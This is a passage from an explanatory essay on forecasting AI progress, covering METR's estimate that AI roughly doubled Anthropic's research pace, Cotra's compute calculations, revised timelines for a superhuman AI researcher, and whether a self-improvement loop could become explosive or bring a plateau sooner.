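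Forecasters using the input method once assumed that human researchers, whose number grows slowly, would develop the algorithms. If AI systems do much of that work, research effort can grow as fast as AI itself. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that this has begun.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely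 tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This is evidence against the rule Whitfill and colleagues derived, at least for one company over one year. The evidence is inconclusive because Anthropic could have given its researchers and their AI systems more computing power for experiments without enlarging its training runs.

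Outsiders would have trouble confirming the speed-up because the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Let T be the growth rate of training compute and A that of the compute multiplier, both on a logarithmic scale. If T stays the same and total growth doubles, A has to rise by a factor x such that

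T + x·A = 2(T + A), so x = 2 + T/A.

If the two inputs had contributed equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. With a smaller contribution from training compute, the factor is closer to two and a half. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the improvement rate rises with the square root of labour. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because researchers who find ideas faster also use up the easy ones faster. Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

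That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People can therefore badly misjudge how AI affects their speed, including whether it helps or hurts. The trial does not show that Anthropic's staff are wrong about being faster, because AI has improved enormously since then.

### From a doubled pace to full automation

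The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts within a week of METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have, or about 80% of a doubling. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The table lists some of their methods.

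| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the recent growth in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Continue the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent, because all of them rely heavily on recent data about Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or if METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates will be too early.

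The group's earlier forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive put the probability of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Either the models or the measurement must be badly wrong. A detailed model of inputs that can be so wrong after three months deserves little confidence in its ten-year forecasts.

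Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

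By the end of November, however, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design and train its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true. If research is becoming harder, AI may have to contribute more and more just to keep progress steady, and an index that rises in a straight line would not show how much it was helping.

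The companies' interests may also affect what they report. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A company selling shares benefits if investors believe it is pulling ahead. But the threshold is part of Anthropic's safety policy, so reaching it could attract unwelcome scrutiny.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

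AI could speed up research considerably without starting a runaway process. Suppose that every improvement in AI, by helping with research, leads to a further improvement r times as large. That one leads to another, r² times as large as the first, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

Suppose each round of improvement is r times the size of the one before. If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25 times the original improvement, and if r is 0.5, it is twice the original. If r is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the total has no limit.

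Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means an r between 0.1 and 0.2 in this simplified version. A 1.7-fold speed-up would imply an r of about 0.4, well above Naam's range but also well below 1. The comparison is rough because Naam's model is more detailed, but it shows that METR's estimate can be right without progress becoming explosive.

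Naam argued in September, before METR's study, that there were no signs of acceleration. That claim is now weaker, but his argument about diminishing returns does not depend on it. Developers must put in exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra also assumes. Naam does not predict a plateau, and expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology. He also points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

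The important question is whether r is rising. Lifland and colleagues tested their model with the added assumption that AI's help had produced only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. In the simplified version of the model, r would then have risen from about 0.17 to 0.4 in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 1 in 2028. But two points cannot establish a trend, and the first is an assumption. The loop could also weaken as researchers wait for experiments to finish, since AI systems that think faster do not shorten training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

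### How faster research could bring a plateau sooner

AI that speeds up research could delay a plateau by finding new methods before the present ones run out. It could also bring a plateau forward by exhausting the present methods sooner. If those methods had ten years of improvement left without the speedup, developers doing research twice as fast would exhaust them in five.

The chance of a plateau depends partly on whether AI is as good at inventing methods as at refining them. In the earlier example, a forecaster gave an 80% chance that today's methods would run out within ten years and a 25% chance that no successor would then be ready, for a 20% chance of a plateau. Faster research might raise the chance that today's methods run out to 95%. If AI also helps to invent successors, the chance that none is ready in time might fall to 10%, and the chance of a plateau would be about 10%.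 If AI only refines existing methods, people would have less time to find a successor before the old methods ran out. The chance that none is ready might then rise to 40%, and the chance of a plateau to 38%.

These numbers are invented, but the same speed-up can move the answer either way. The evidence doesn't settle which direction is more likely. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that AI can find new ideas when a computer can check the result. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, and designing a new training method may require similar judgement.

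Progress could also slow sharply once the loop stops strengthening. Cotra explains that researchers who have sped up must keep speeding up to hold the new pace, because each further improvement takes more work. If AI's speed-up of research stayed at tenfold from now on, the pace of progress would drift back towards what growth in staff and computing power could support. A chart of capability would then bend as if approaching a ceiling, even though AI was helping as much as before.

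### Why the method weakens after about five years

Input forecasters can follow orders and construction for only a few years ahead. Beyond that, they have to extrapolate trends in spending and prices, and small disagreements about those trends lead to very different forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects effective compute to keep growing twelvefold a year, and another expects training compute to stop growing soon, leaving only the threefold yearly improvement from algorithms. Both start from today's time horizon of about 40 hours and agree on how effective compute affects it. Neither forecasts a plateau, but in five years the time horizon would be nearly 8 working years by the first forecast and about 14 working weeks by the second. In ten years it would be about 2,900 working years by the first and about 4 working years by the second.

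The inputs also begin to affect one another. How much investors will spend depends on how much AI earns, which depends on how capable it is. Capable AI could design cheaper chips or better algorithms, and a fall in investment could delay both. A forecaster can treat these effects as small over two or three years, but a twenty-year forecast requires estimates of chip prices, AI revenue and the share of research that AI does itself, each of which depends on the other two.
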